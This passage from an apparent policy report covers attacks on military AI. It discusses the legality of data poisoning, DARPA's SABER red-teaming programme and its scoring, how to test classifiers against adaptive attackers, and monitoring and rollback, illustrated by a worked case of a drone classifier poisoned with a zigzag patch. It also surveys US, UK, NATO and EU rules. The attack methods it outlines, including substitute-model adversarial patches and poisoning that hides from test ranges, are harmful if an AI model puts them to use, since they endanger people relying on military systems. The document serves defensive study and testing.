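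The rule against intervention applies below that threshold. It forbids a state from coercing another over matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. According to Corn and Jensen, whether poisoning data breaks this rule depends on the purpose, and whether the data belongs to a ministry or a private company doesn't settle the question. Secretly making a classifier worse may not be coercion, because it slows China down without forcing it to choose anything. Threatening to corrupt more models unless Beijing changes a policy looks much more like coercion. A critic could object that ruining a programme takes a choice away from its owner as surely as a threat does, and the two lawyers accept that some operations might break the rule. They say that states' practice gives little guidance, and that they are not advocating such operations.

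States also disagree about sovereignty. Britain has said that international law contains no separate rule against violating another state's sovereignty by cyber means, whereas France says that a cyberattack on its systems can violate its sovereignty. On the French view, breaking into a contractor's server to change labels could be unlawful even without coercion. An attacker could more easily defend publishing misleading pictures on its own website and waiting for the contractor to download them, because it would not enter anyone else's system.

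An operation that international law allows can still break the target country's domestic law. An engineer caught poisoning a Chinese military dataset, for example, would face prosecution in China.

### Would attacking AI make war more likely?

Speed is one reason for caution. PLA Daily warned in May 2020 that AI shortens the time an opponent has to respond, which makes striking first more tempting. In *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, Watson imagines a crisis in the western Pacific in which software combines satellite and radar data and issues an alert that an opponent may be preparing to deploy missiles. Leaders get recommended responses within minutes, before anyone is certain what is happening. Small errors in the data can spread quickly through connected systems, so a deliberately planted error could too.

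An attack could also cause a crisis if the victim discovers it. Suppose Chinese engineers find a backdoor in one targeting model. They can't prove that their other models have no backdoors, and their leaders may fear that the enemy will disable more weapons when war begins. Some leaders would withdraw the models and wait, but others might want to act while their weapons still work. An accidental fault could produce the same suspicion. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, argues that military AI doesn't create new kinds of vulnerability but does leave more room for human error and miscalculation.

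The reply is that corrupting a model kills fewer people than bombing the base that uses it. Conti presents poisoning as a way to weaken an enemy without open confrontation. He expects commanders who distrust their software to hesitate or go back to slower human decisions. The Chinese scholars Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020) also doubt that AI is so destabilising. They argue in a Peking University journal that military AI doesn't upset the stability that nuclear deterrence provides, though they were writing about AI in war generally, not attacks on AI systems.

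Poisoning an enemy's system reduces violence only if the enemy responds by holding fire. Conti counts both misfires and hesitation as benefits of poisoning, and accepts that an enemy might keep using a corrupted system because it still destroys things. He also foresees that the enemy could blame the United States if such a system killed civilians.

The kind of system also matters. A general who loses confidence in a truck detector can send a patrol to look, but there may be only minutes to check a missile warning. A government that found a backdoor in a missile-warning system also couldn't know whether the intruder wanted to study the system or blind it before a nuclear strike.

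## How can a military AI system be tested against a determined adversary?

An army can try to find the weaknesses in its own AI before an enemy does, usually by employing a red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission. Red teams are slow and expensive, so an army may be tempted to rely on an ordinary accuracy test instead.

### What 300 trials without a failure prove

Suppose an air force shows its vehicle classifier 300 scenes, drawn at random from those its drones usually meet, and the classifier gets every one right. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^{300}$. The engineers want to know how high $p$ could be before that chance drops to 5 per cent:

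$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.01$$

They can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the classifier fails on less than about 1 per cent of such scenes. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials.

This limit applies only to scenes drawn the same way as the 300, and an enemy does not pick scenes at random. Suppose the classifier fails on one scene in 10,000. It will pass the 300-trial test 97 per cent of the time. But an enemy who captures a drone and shows its camera 30 random scenes a second will find a failure in under six minutes on average. If the enemy can recreate that scene around every tank, the classifier may miss nearly all of them.

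The trials also have to be independent. If the engineers film ten tanks for one second each, they get 300 frames, but the system will mostly be right or wrong on all 30 frames of any one tank. With only ten independent trials, the limit on the failure rate rises from 1 per cent to 26 per cent.

### SABER's ground vehicle and drone

DARPA created the SABER programme to find out how well attacks on AI work in battlefield conditions. In its call for bids, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the agency complains that most researchers have had full access to the model and complete control over its inputs. It regards their results as an upper bound on what an attack could achieve in practice. That bound may hold for a single attack, but a combination of attacks could do more damage than any of them alone. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian,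 says in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that nobody has fully explored such combinations.

Bastian (2025) told bidders in a set of slides that "operational AI red-teaming does not exist". The Pentagon has a standard sequence of cybersecurity tests, but he found no equivalent for AI, no test grounds, and no adequate guidelines for certifying AI red teams.

SABER plans two exercises on systems that the armed forces could use within one to three years:

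| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System | Self-driving ground vehicle | Rotary-wing drone |
| Task | Cross terrain to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Red team's aim | Reduce its average speed | Make the mission fail |
| Expected sensors | Camera, thermal, GPS, lidar, radar | Camera, possibly thermal |
| Planned location | Seattle | West Point, New York |

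The ground vehicle may be one from RACER, DARPA's programme for off-road driving. A bidder's question in DARPA's *SABER Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) mentioned RACER, and DARPA's answer neither confirmed nor corrected this. According to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026), RACER vehicles can drive without GPS, so jamming GPS would probably not help the red team much.

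The red team can combine physical methods, adversarial AI, hacking and electronic warfare. For example, it might steal pictures from the vehicle's database, train a substitute model on them, use that model to compute an adversarial pattern, and place the printed pattern beside the track. It might also interfere with the lidar, since DARPA expects the team to deal with several sensors at once. In one of DARPA's examples, an intruder poisons the training data so that the model performs badly in one environment but still performs well on test ranges.

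SABER requires every attack to work through the AI. The red team may break in and alter the AI's weights so that the vehicle steers badly, but it may not take over the steering directly. This restriction helps researchers isolate the risk that AI adds, though a real enemy would take whichever route was easier. SABER also does not cover language models or the development of defences, although the red team will share what it learns with the system's developers.

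Under the original announcement, the red team gets no passwords, model weights or pre-installed backdoors, so it has to gain access itself. In later answers to bidders, DARPA said the exercises would compare white-, grey-, black- and hidden-box access. Grey-box access usually means partial knowledge of the model. DARPA doesn't define hidden-box access, but the term presumably means the team can't even query the model. The comparison could help settle a dispute about RAND's conclusion that real attackers know too little to pose much of a threat.

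### How SABER scores an attack

DARPA measures the red team's effectiveness with a score called ARTE:

$$\text{ARTE}=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C}$$

$P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack, so a lower $P$ means more damage. $T$ and $C$ are the attack's time and cost, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weights $\theta$ add up to 1 and set how much each factor matters. The table applies the formula to three invented attacks.

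| Attack | $P$ | $T$ | $C$ | ARTE, equal weights | ARTE, 80% weight on damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern beside the track | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 3.75 | 2.33 |
| Break-in that alters the weights | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 2.14 | 4.76 |
| Poster with no effect | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.73 | 1.23 |

With equal weights, a useless poster scores higher than a break-in that cuts the vehicle's performance by 90 per cent, because the poster is quick and cheap. DARPA plans to choose the weights to suit each exercise, so readers will need to know them to interpret any future results. An intelligence service preparing for one important operation would probably care much more about damage than cost.

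Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments, each about a week long. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing tools, which gives a baseline. DARPA wants the score to be 10 per cent above the baseline in the third month, 20 per cent in the sixth and 40 per cent in the ninth. Part of any improvement may come from the team's growing familiarity with the vehicle rather than from better tools. The targets measure the attackers' progress, so meeting them wouldn't show whether the vehicle is safe to use.

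### Contracts but no public results

DARPA expected SABER to begin in November 2025, but the first known contract, worth $3,888,370, went to BAE Systems on 1 February 2026, according to SAM Daily's copy of the official notice, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). The contract database HigherGov (2026) lists 51 bids. Lockheed Martin received $4.7 million the same month, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

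If SABER's 24-month schedule started with BAE's contract, the first exercise should run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the second from March to November 2027. No results are public, and they may never be published in full, because participants need secret clearance and DARPA has to approve any publication.

### Earlier tools and tests

SABER follows GARD, a DARPA programme on defending machine learning against deception. When it announced GARD, DARPA (2019) said existing defences protected only against specific attacks chosen in advance. GARD therefore funded both new defences and better ways to evaluate defences.

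GARD produced Armory, a virtual testbed where researchers run a defence against known attacks in set scenarios. According to DARPA (2021), they can also change the scenarios and repeat the test, which makes defences easier to compare. The attacks come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that predates GARD and covers evasion, poisoning, model extraction and attempts to learn about the training data. GARD also released APRICOT, a dataset of physical adversarial patches. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* reports that Google contributed self-study material with "test dummies" for developers to practise on.

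These tools help engineers avoid repeating old mistakes, but a library of known attacks can't show how well a defence will work against a new one. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office has since used an extension of the toolbox, called HEART, in its own software for testing vision models.

The same office has also tried crowdsourcing. In January 2025, it announced that more than 200 clinicians and health analysts had tested three language models on summarising medical notes and answering medical questions. They reported over 800 possible weaknesses and biases. These findings are useful for deciding what to fix, but they don't give a failure rate, because the participants were looking for failures. The participants were also medical staff rather than trained attackers, so the exercise provides little evidence of how the models would withstand an attack by a hostile state.

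In March 2026, the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a common system to test AI from any developer. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*, reports that the system should run automated attacks, simulate failing networks, and compare the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The project is called Mystic Depot, and its benchmarks are supposed to be hard to game, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* (2026). Automated attacks could make frequent testing affordable, but developers can prepare for a fixed set of attacks. The Army has built its own testing platform, ARGUS, which the U.S. Army's *CECOM ASIC hosts Summer 2026 System Security Engineering Forum* (2026) describes as a tool for stress-testing models.

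Britain announced its Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024, with £8.22 million in initial government funding. The partners include the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the defence ministry's research laboratory, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Oxford. The laboratory's scope is broader than SABER's because it studies how states could use AI in cyberattacks as well as how to protect AI.

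An earlier allied trial was closer to SABER's first exercise. In late 2023, Britain, Australia and the United States tested robotic vehicles in South Australia under electronic, laser and navigation attacks. Their public announcement described the methods but did not give failure rates.

### From mission harm to a retest

The first step in a sound test is to decide which harms matter. For a drone classifier, these might be a strike on a bus or a missed tank column. Testers often start with the model instead and measure something convenient, such as how far a patch lowers its confidence, even though a large drop may not be enough to hide a tank. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) criticises the field for concentrating on flaws in individual models and neglecting how models, users and their surroundings interact. Bastian makes a similar complaint in SIGNAL Media's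 *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. SABER's main measures, average speed and mission success, are better because a commander would care about both.

The testers then describe the attacker they are imitating, including its goal, budget, skills and patience. A common mistake is to call a model "robust" without saying against whom. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen (2025) argue that AI testers should adopt the methods of cyber red teams, which already imitate realistic opponents under formal rules of engagement. For the drone, the rules might specify whether a tester may play a corrupt labelling contractor, and how the team should protect any real targeting data it obtains.

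A red team with a login and two weeks is a poor substitute for an intelligence service that has years. White-box access, which lets the team inspect the system's internals, partly makes up for the lack of time because the team can calculate attacks that an outsider would have to find by trial and error. But a successful white-box attack doesn't show how easily an enemy could get the same knowledge. The owner therefore needs some tests with full access to find flaws, and others with little or no access to judge how hard those flaws are to exploit.

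The red team also has to adapt its attacks to the system's defences. This requires knowing how the defences work and having time to try again after each failure. A standard set of attacks, run once, can have a success rate of zero against a defence that adaptive attacks would break. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), although their designers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past 12 recent defences for language models, most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, though most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Designers may stop testing too early because they want their defence to work, so someone else should attack it.

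After attacking the components, the team tests the whole system in the field with its usual operators. SABER's red team has to influence the decisions of a human supervisor as well as the software. Field trials often go wrong when operators know an attack is coming and watch more carefully than usual. Mixing attacked and ordinary missions in random order reduces this problem and also shows whether operators become so suspicious that they reject correct advice.

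Field trials produce few results, so testers should decide beforehand what to measure, and they should report the uncertainty in their findings. Suppose a drone completes 18 of 20 ordinary missions but only 12 of 20 under attack. If the attack had no effect, chance alone would still produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 6 per cent of the time. Testers should also count missions in which the drone detected an attack and shut itself down, because an enemy who only wanted the drone out of the air would have succeeded, even though the developer may call the shutdown a success.

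Finally, the owner has to repeat the test after each update, because the 300 trials without a failure applied only to the old weights. Engineers often rerun saved attacks against the new version, which helps catch old faults that have returned. But a pass is weak evidence of security, because the red team computed those attacks for a different model, so it has to compute new ones. An army that updates its drones every week can't hold a field exercise each time, so it might run automated attacks weekly and bring the full team back after a major change to the model, sensors or defences.

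### Open or secret testing?

GARD's manager, Bruce Draper, argued for open testing. MeriTalk quotes him comparing it to cryptography, where methods have improved because outsiders were allowed to attack them. The broken defences are evidence for his view, since many looked sound until someone other than their designers attacked them.

Users can replace a broken cipher, but Sinha and colleagues point out that AI systems often contain flaws that nobody can patch, which changes what testers should disclose and fix first. For example, publishing a pattern that hides tanks from a drone already in service could get people killed before the army can retrain the model.

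An army could publish its methods and its results on stand-in models, and keep the weights and working attacks secret. But officials can also use secrecy to hide embarrassing results. Showing the full results to an office that neither bought nor built the system would help. For SABER, a suitable candidate is the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which DARPA lists among the offices it wants to adopt the programme's work.

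### Should vendors test their own models?

Vendors know their models best and can attack them every day with full access. The Pentagon would be foolish to go without that testing. But a vendor has a financial reason to use weak attacks or stop early, and the buyer may see only the results the vendor chooses to publish.

Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to fund regular exercises in which expert teams try to corrupt the models of leading AI companies, starting with one or two companies that volunteer. Each team would need both hackers and machine-learning specialists, because the hackers usually know little about attacks on models and the specialists may lack the skills of a state's intelligence service. A voluntary pilot is a sensible way to work out the method, but the companies most confident in their security may be the most likely to volunteer, so the results could make the industry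 look more secure than it is.

Independence is also a concern when the red team comes from industry. BAE Systems and Lockheed Martin, which will develop SABER's attack techniques, also sell weapons to the Pentagon. DARPA reduces this conflict of interest by having a government team plan, run and evaluate the exercises.

### What a passed exercise is worth

A red team that breaks a system proves that it has a flaw. When the team fails, the system may be secure, or the team may have been too weak or run out of time. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the drone has a serious flaw, and the team would find such a flaw with probability $d$. If it finds nothing, the chance that a flaw remains is

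$$P(\text{flaw}\mid\text{none found})=\frac{0.5(1-d)}{0.5(1-d)+0.5}=\frac{1-d}{2-d}$$

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a system has a serious flaw before a team tests it. If the team would find 80 per cent of serious flaws, a pass lowers that chance to about 17 per cent. If the team would find only 20 per cent, the chance is still 44 per cent after a pass. A pass is therefore evidence of security, but its strength depends on the team's skill, time and access.

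An army can estimate $d$ by secretly planting flaws before the exercise, much as NIST planted backdoors for TrojAI, and counting how many the red team finds. If the team finds eight of ten planted flaws, its failure to find any others is fairly reassuring. But the army can plant only flaws of kinds it already knows about, so the estimate may be too high for a new kind of attack.

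## What protects a system in service, and what do governments require?

No test can rule out every flaw, so an army also has to detect attacks on systems in use, limit the damage and recover. Most of the methods come from ordinary cybersecurity and factory quality control.

### Logs and warning signs

If a drone misses a tank, investigators will want to know what image the classifier received, which version of the weights it was running, what score it gave and what the operator did next. The system has to log all of this, and an agent's log also has to include every document it read and every tool call it made. The logs belong on a separate computer that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones, so that an intruder who controls the main server can't erase the evidence.

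Video fills storage quickly, so a drone might keep only the pictures its classifier labeled with low confidence, plus a random one in every thousand. The random pictures are important because a successful attack can make the classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence.

Engineers also watch for shifts in a model's inputs and outputs. Suppose the classifier examines 1,000 vehicles a day on one road and normally labels about 50 of them military. If the vehicles are independent, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 7. An alarm set at three standard deviations would sound only when the count fell below 30. An enemy who hid 10 vehicles a day would therefore rarely set it off.

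A more sensitive alarm adds up the small daily shortfalls. If $x_t$ is the count on day $t$, the running total is

$$C_t=\max\big(0,\ C_{t-1}+(50-x_t)-5\big)$$

Subtracting 5 each day allows for ordinary variation. Staff investigate when the total reaches 30. On average, the alarm would then take roughly this long to sound:

| Vehicles hidden each day | Average time to an alarm |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 week |
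| 5 | 1 month |
| 2 | 10 months |
| None (a false alarm) | 8 years |

Real traffic is much less regular, so a holiday or a snowstorm would also set off the alarm. Staff would have to loosen the limit or compare the count with another source, such as radar. A patient enemy can stay under any limit, and a backdoor that hides two vehicles on one important day produces no trend to detect.

### Limits, fallback and rollback

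An alarm comes too late if the system has already done the damage. An agency can reduce that risk by letting an AI agent draft messages but not send them, or by capping how many files it opens in an hour. The limits can also tighten automatically after an alarm, so that an agent normally allowed to send messages can't do so until someone has checked the logs. But an enemy who learns how to set off the alarm can use it to slow everyone down, so staff must still be able to work under the tighter limits.

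A fallback is a way to carry on without the suspect model, such as a different sensor or a team of analysts. Staff need to practise using it. If one Army corps really does with about 20 people the work that once took 2,000, those 20 could do only about 1 per cent of it by hand, so their commander should decide in advance which tasks to keep. A second model is a poor fallback if it was trained on the same data as the first, because it may have the same backdoor.

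Engineers can also roll back to an earlier version that they trust, but choosing one can be difficult. If a contractor began mislabelling pictures in March, every version trained on those pictures is suspect, even if it passed its tests. A version from February avoids the mislabelled pictures but brings back every weakness that the engineers have fixed since then. Restoring an agent's weights may not be enough, because an attacker could also have altered its saved notes, its knowledge base or the template around each question. The agency needs dated copies of those as well.

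### From first sign to return to service

Suppose a classifier labels vehicles that an army's drones observe on a supply route, while radar separately estimates each vehicle's size and movement. The two usually disagree about two vehicles a day. One day they disagree about nine, all of which the classifier labelled "civilian" but whose radar measurements matched armoured carriers. If disagreements occur independently, nine or more would occur by chance on only about one day in 4,000.

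The duty officer preserves the logs and stops anyone from updating the model. Until investigators find the cause, a "civilian" label no longer exempts a vehicle from human review. The officer also has to tell the units that a vehicle with a doubtful label is unidentified, and that nobody may treat it as a target merely because the software might be wrong.

On Tuesday, the investigators look at the nine pictures and find a white zigzag on every roof. The model file's hash matches the approved one, so nobody has altered the file since its approval. The investigators then paste the zigzag onto 50 trusted pictures of carriers, and the classifier labels 46 of them "civilian". When they use a white circle of the same size instead, it mislabels only three. The zigzag itself is therefore causing the errors, not just any mark on the roof.

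That still leaves two kinds of attack. The enemy may have computed the zigzag to fool this model, or someone may have planted it in the training data. An older version of the classifier mislabels only four of the 50 pictures, but this doesn't show which attack occurred, because a pattern computed for the new weights might also fail to fool the older version. The investigators search the training data and find 180 carriers with zigzags, all labelled "civilian" by the same contractor. When engineers retrain the model without those pictures, it mislabels three of the 50, which is strong evidence that the training data was poisoned.

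In other cases, different evidence would point to another cause:

| Cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Tampering with the model file | The hash differs from the approved one |
| Poisoned training data | Suspicious examples, and a fault that disappears when engineers retrain without them |
| Evasion attack | A pattern that fools the model, with nothing like it in the training data |
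| Ordinary error | Failures that follow the weather or vehicle type and affect both sides' vehicles |
| Faulty sensor | Correct answers from the same model on another camera's pictures |

Even the 180 labels might have an innocent explanation, such as a misunderstood instruction, but sabotage is much more likely now that the enemy is painting zigzags on its carriers. Counter-intelligence officers will have to find out who did it, which may take months, but the engineers can repair the model without knowing.

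On Wednesday, the army rolls the drones back to the older version. It warns allies who use the same data, and analysts search months of logs for other vehicles with the zigzag mark, because commanders may have relied on false reports about them. One argument for delaying the rollback is that analysts can use the zigzag to look for military vehicles while the enemy still believes the trick works. But the enemy could paint it on buses too, so a zigzag doesn't prove that a vehicle is military.

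Before the retrained model returns to service, a red team attacks it again, and it runs alongside the older version for two weeks without influencing decisions. One unit then uses it before the others. The army should set the pass mark before these trials begin, and someone other than the developer should decide whether the model has met it. Otherwise, pressure to get the drones back into full service could lower the standard.

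### When two checks fail together

Armies often add a second check to compensate for weaknesses in the first. Suppose a filter and a human reviewer each miss 30 per cent of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, 9 per cent of attacks get past both. If every attack that fools the filter also fools the reviewer, the second check adds nothing and 30 per cent still get through.

Most pairs of checks probably fall somewhere between these extremes. If each check misses a share $p$ of attacks and the correlation between their failures is $\rho$, the share that gets past both is

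$$P(\text{both fail})=p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

| Correlation | Attacks that pass both checks | Chance that at least one of ten independent tries passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 89% |
| 1 | 30% | 97% |

Ten tries will often succeed even against independent checks, so staff should also react to failed attempts.

An army can measure how much the two checks' failures overlap by running the same attacks against both. If 60 of 200 attacks beat the filter and 60 beat the reviewer, about 18 should beat both if the failures are independent. If 45 beat both, the checks share a weakness. This test may still understate the risk, because an attacker who can practise against copies of both checks will look for the 45 that work and use only those.

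Checks are less likely to fail together when they rely on different information. The same wording may get past two language-model filters built on the same base model. A limit that prevents an agent from sending any files applies however a request is worded, and a patrol that drives to the bridge can check it without relying on the agent's summary.

### What Congress ordered

The main US rules on attacks against military AI are in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy, enacted on 18 December 2025. Section 1512 requires the Secretary of Defense to develop and carry out a department-wide policy on the security of AI. The section is reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025).

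The policy has to address malicious model files, tampering with models, data leaks, prompt injection, model extraction, jailbreaks and supply chain attacks. It must also cover security throughout a system's life, set standards for testing and monitoring, and include staff training. The list of threats fits chatbots better than drones because it omits adversarial patches and other evasion attacks, although the required standards on "unauthorized manipulation" could cover them.

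According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the Pentagon must develop a security framework that addresses insider threats, counterfeit parts, data poisoning, tampering and theft, and that covers continuous monitoring and incident reporting. It must then change its purchasing rules so that companies that develop, run, store or host its AI follow the framework. The protected material includes model weights, source code, training data and the software used to test the model.

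The strictest requirements, for the most capable models, must give protection similar to that of the government's national security systems. Unlike RAND's security levels, they have to reduce the risk of tampering as well as theft. But Congress told the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development. The text sets a date for a progress update but not for finishing the framework.

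*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (AGORA, 2025) creates a team, under the Chief Digital and AI Officer, to write a standard method for assessing the Pentagon's models. The method must cover performance, documentation, testing and security, and the level of assessment must depend on how risky the use is. The Pentagon then has to assess all its "major" AI systems.

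| Duty | Section | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the assessment team | 1533 | 1 June 2026 |
| Develop and carry out the AI security policy | 1512 | 16 June 2026 |
| Update Congress on the supplier framework | 1513 | 16 June 2026 |
| Report to Congress on security practices and gaps | 1512 | 31 August 2026 |
| Name organisations to lead on different uses of AI | 1533 | 1 January 2027 |
| Finish the standard assessment method | 1533 | 1 June 2027 |
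| Finish assessing major systems | 1533 | 1 January 2028 |

A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. It must also support military operations or other departmental work, and be part of, or significantly affect, an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. GenAI.mil and Maven have far more than 500 users. A target classifier used by a few dozen drone crews might not qualify, even though its mistakes could kill people sooner than an office chatbot's could.

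The act also leaves the Pentagon to decide how many failures are acceptable. Apollo Research's commentary *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) recommends setting acceptable failure rates in advance and comparing the test results with them. Apollo tests advanced models for deceptive behaviour and stands to gain from more testing, but its advice is sound for the same reason that an army should set a pass mark before it returns a repaired model to service.

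The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes two related provisions. One bans the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek and from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with waivers for purposes such as research and counter-intelligence. The other requires the Secretary to give Congress a certification before abolishing certain cyber red teams.

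### What the Pentagon has delivered

There is no public confirmation that the Pentagon finished the section 1512 policy by 16 June 2026 or sent its report to Congress by 31 August. The act doesn't require the Pentagon to publish either document, so both may exist. About three weeks before the August deadline, *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, described the report as still owed.

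On 17 November, a senior official discussed plans to make AI a "fundamental requirement" of training for cybersecurity staff (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*). Those plans may help to meet the act's training duty, but they don't show that the wider policy exists.

The Pentagon has also delayed part of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), its scheme for checking that contractors protect sensitive information on their networks. In the first phase, contractors mostly assess themselves. The second phase would have required many more of them to pass an outside assessment from 10 November 2026. According to the Washington Examiner article, the Pentagon suspended that phase on 13 July and began a review meant to reduce the burden on companies while preserving security.

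The suspension doesn't change any deadline in the act. It most clearly affects section 1513, because Congress wanted the AI framework to extend existing schemes, including CMMC, as far as feasible. Officials now have to either build on a scheme that may change or put AI requirements into contracts separately, which the section allows. The suspension affects the section 1512 policy less directly, but the August report was supposed to identify security gaps, and a lack of outside checks on contractors looks like one.

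Certification would not have solved the problem of corrupted models. An assessor can confirm that a contractor limits access to its servers without knowing that an authorised employee is mislabelling pictures.

### A system for reporting incidents

In May 2026, a House subcommittee proposed a central programme for reporting AI incidents and weaknesses across the Pentagon. The proposal, in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would require prompt reports when an AI system causes unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits or seriously degrades a mission. It would also cover near misses, probably including the chatbot error that nearly led to the boarding of a Chinese ship. Nobody would have to prove that an enemy caused an error before reporting it.

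Under the proposal, one official would collect the reports, look for patterns and arrange access to the necessary logs and model information. The proposal would also protect soldiers and contractors from retaliation if they reported problems in good faith. After the most serious incidents, the Pentagon would need a written plan and proof that any fixes were in place before it continued to use the system. This requirement is stricter than a duty to investigate. Some commanders would object to losing a tool in the middle of a campaign, but a tested fallback would make the rule easier to follow.

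The same draft calls for a way to put new AI models on the Pentagon's main platforms within 30 days of their public release, along with adversarial testing, supply chain checks and a register of model versions. The register would help engineers roll back to an earlier version, but 30 days leaves little time for a red team to find a weakness, let alone for the developer to fix it.

The reporting programme is not yet law. The House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that a Senate vote to begin debate on the defence bill failed on 14 July and that the Senate was still deadlocked in early November. Negotiators have been working on a compromise text, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On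 ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. The programme will take effect only if negotiators include it and both chambers pass the compromise text.

A separate Senate bill, S. 5601, would put reporting duties on the largest suppliers. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, it would apply to companies that have at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts and either have spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that has. They would have to report known or suspected theft, sabotage or manipulation of their models, and renew their security declarations every 90 days. They would have 72 hours to report anything that posed an acute risk to national security. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 29 September, and it went to the Armed Services Committee.

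### Official guidance for running AI

In April 2024, the NSA published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* with CISA, the FBI and cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is for organisations that run someone else's AI on their own computers or in a private cloud. The agencies advise them to log inputs, outputs and errors, watch for unauthorised changes to the model, keep its weights in protected storage, and prepare to roll back automatically, with a person as a safeguard. They also recommend fully evaluating each new version before it goes into service. The advice is sensible, but it isn't binding and it predates the military's mass use of agents. The agencies added guidance on training data in 2025.

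Congress has since directed the NSA to identify weaknesses in AI and its supply chain and to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states. The Congressional Research Service says this requirement is in section 6601 of the 2026 act.

NIST is developing "control overlays" for AI. Its main catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, covers matters such as who may log in and what a system must record. An overlay selects the controls that matter for one kind of system and explains how to adapt them. In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for five cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. A control on user access, for example, might also have to limit which tools an agent can use. The overlays could matter a great deal to Pentagon suppliers, because section 1513 directs officials to draw on NIST's 800 series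 where feasible.

The Pentagon's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* adapts the department's usual process for approving computer systems to AI. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. Under this instruction, teams developing proprietary software may use only AI services that meet the guide's security requirements and have formal approval. Suppliers must let officials audit and monitor the services, and teams must record which models, versions and important datasets they used.

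An investigator would need those records to find every program that a corrupted model helped write. The instruction also treats AI-written code as unverified and requires a person to approve changes to security or safety functions. It applies to software development, so it doesn't provide the same protection for a drone's classifier or an analyst's chatbot.

### Britain, NATO and the European Union

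Britain's defence ministry published a policy called *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936) in November 2024. It sets safety, security and other requirements for the ministry's own teams throughout a system's life. The ministry can change this policy without a vote in Parliament, whereas the Pentagon can't waive section 1512 on its own. In January 2025 the British government also published a voluntary code of practice on AI security, which asks organisations to monitor their systems and to prepare and test plans for incidents and recovery.

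NATO members agreed on six principles for using AI in 2021 and revised their AI strategy in 2024. The governability principle requires that people be able to detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that misbehaves, and the traceability principle requires that they be able to review how a system works. These principles support many of the measures in the zigzag example, but they are political commitments, and each ally decides how to apply them. NATO has no inspector who can take an ally's unsafe classifier out of service.

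The European Union's AI Act is binding law and, unlike section 1512, names data poisoning and adversarial examples. It requires high-risk systems to have suitable protection against both, and has rules on logging and on reporting serious incidents. But the act exempts systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the act's preamble states that international law is a more suitable framework for military AI.

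The exemption depends on how people use a system, not on who built it. If a company sells the same vehicle classifier to an army and a police force, the police force's copy may have to meet the act's requirements while the army's doesn't. The army could still benefit from the civilian rules if the company makes one secure product for both customers. The army could also write the act's security requirements into its own contract.

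### The "supply chain risk" label on Anthropic

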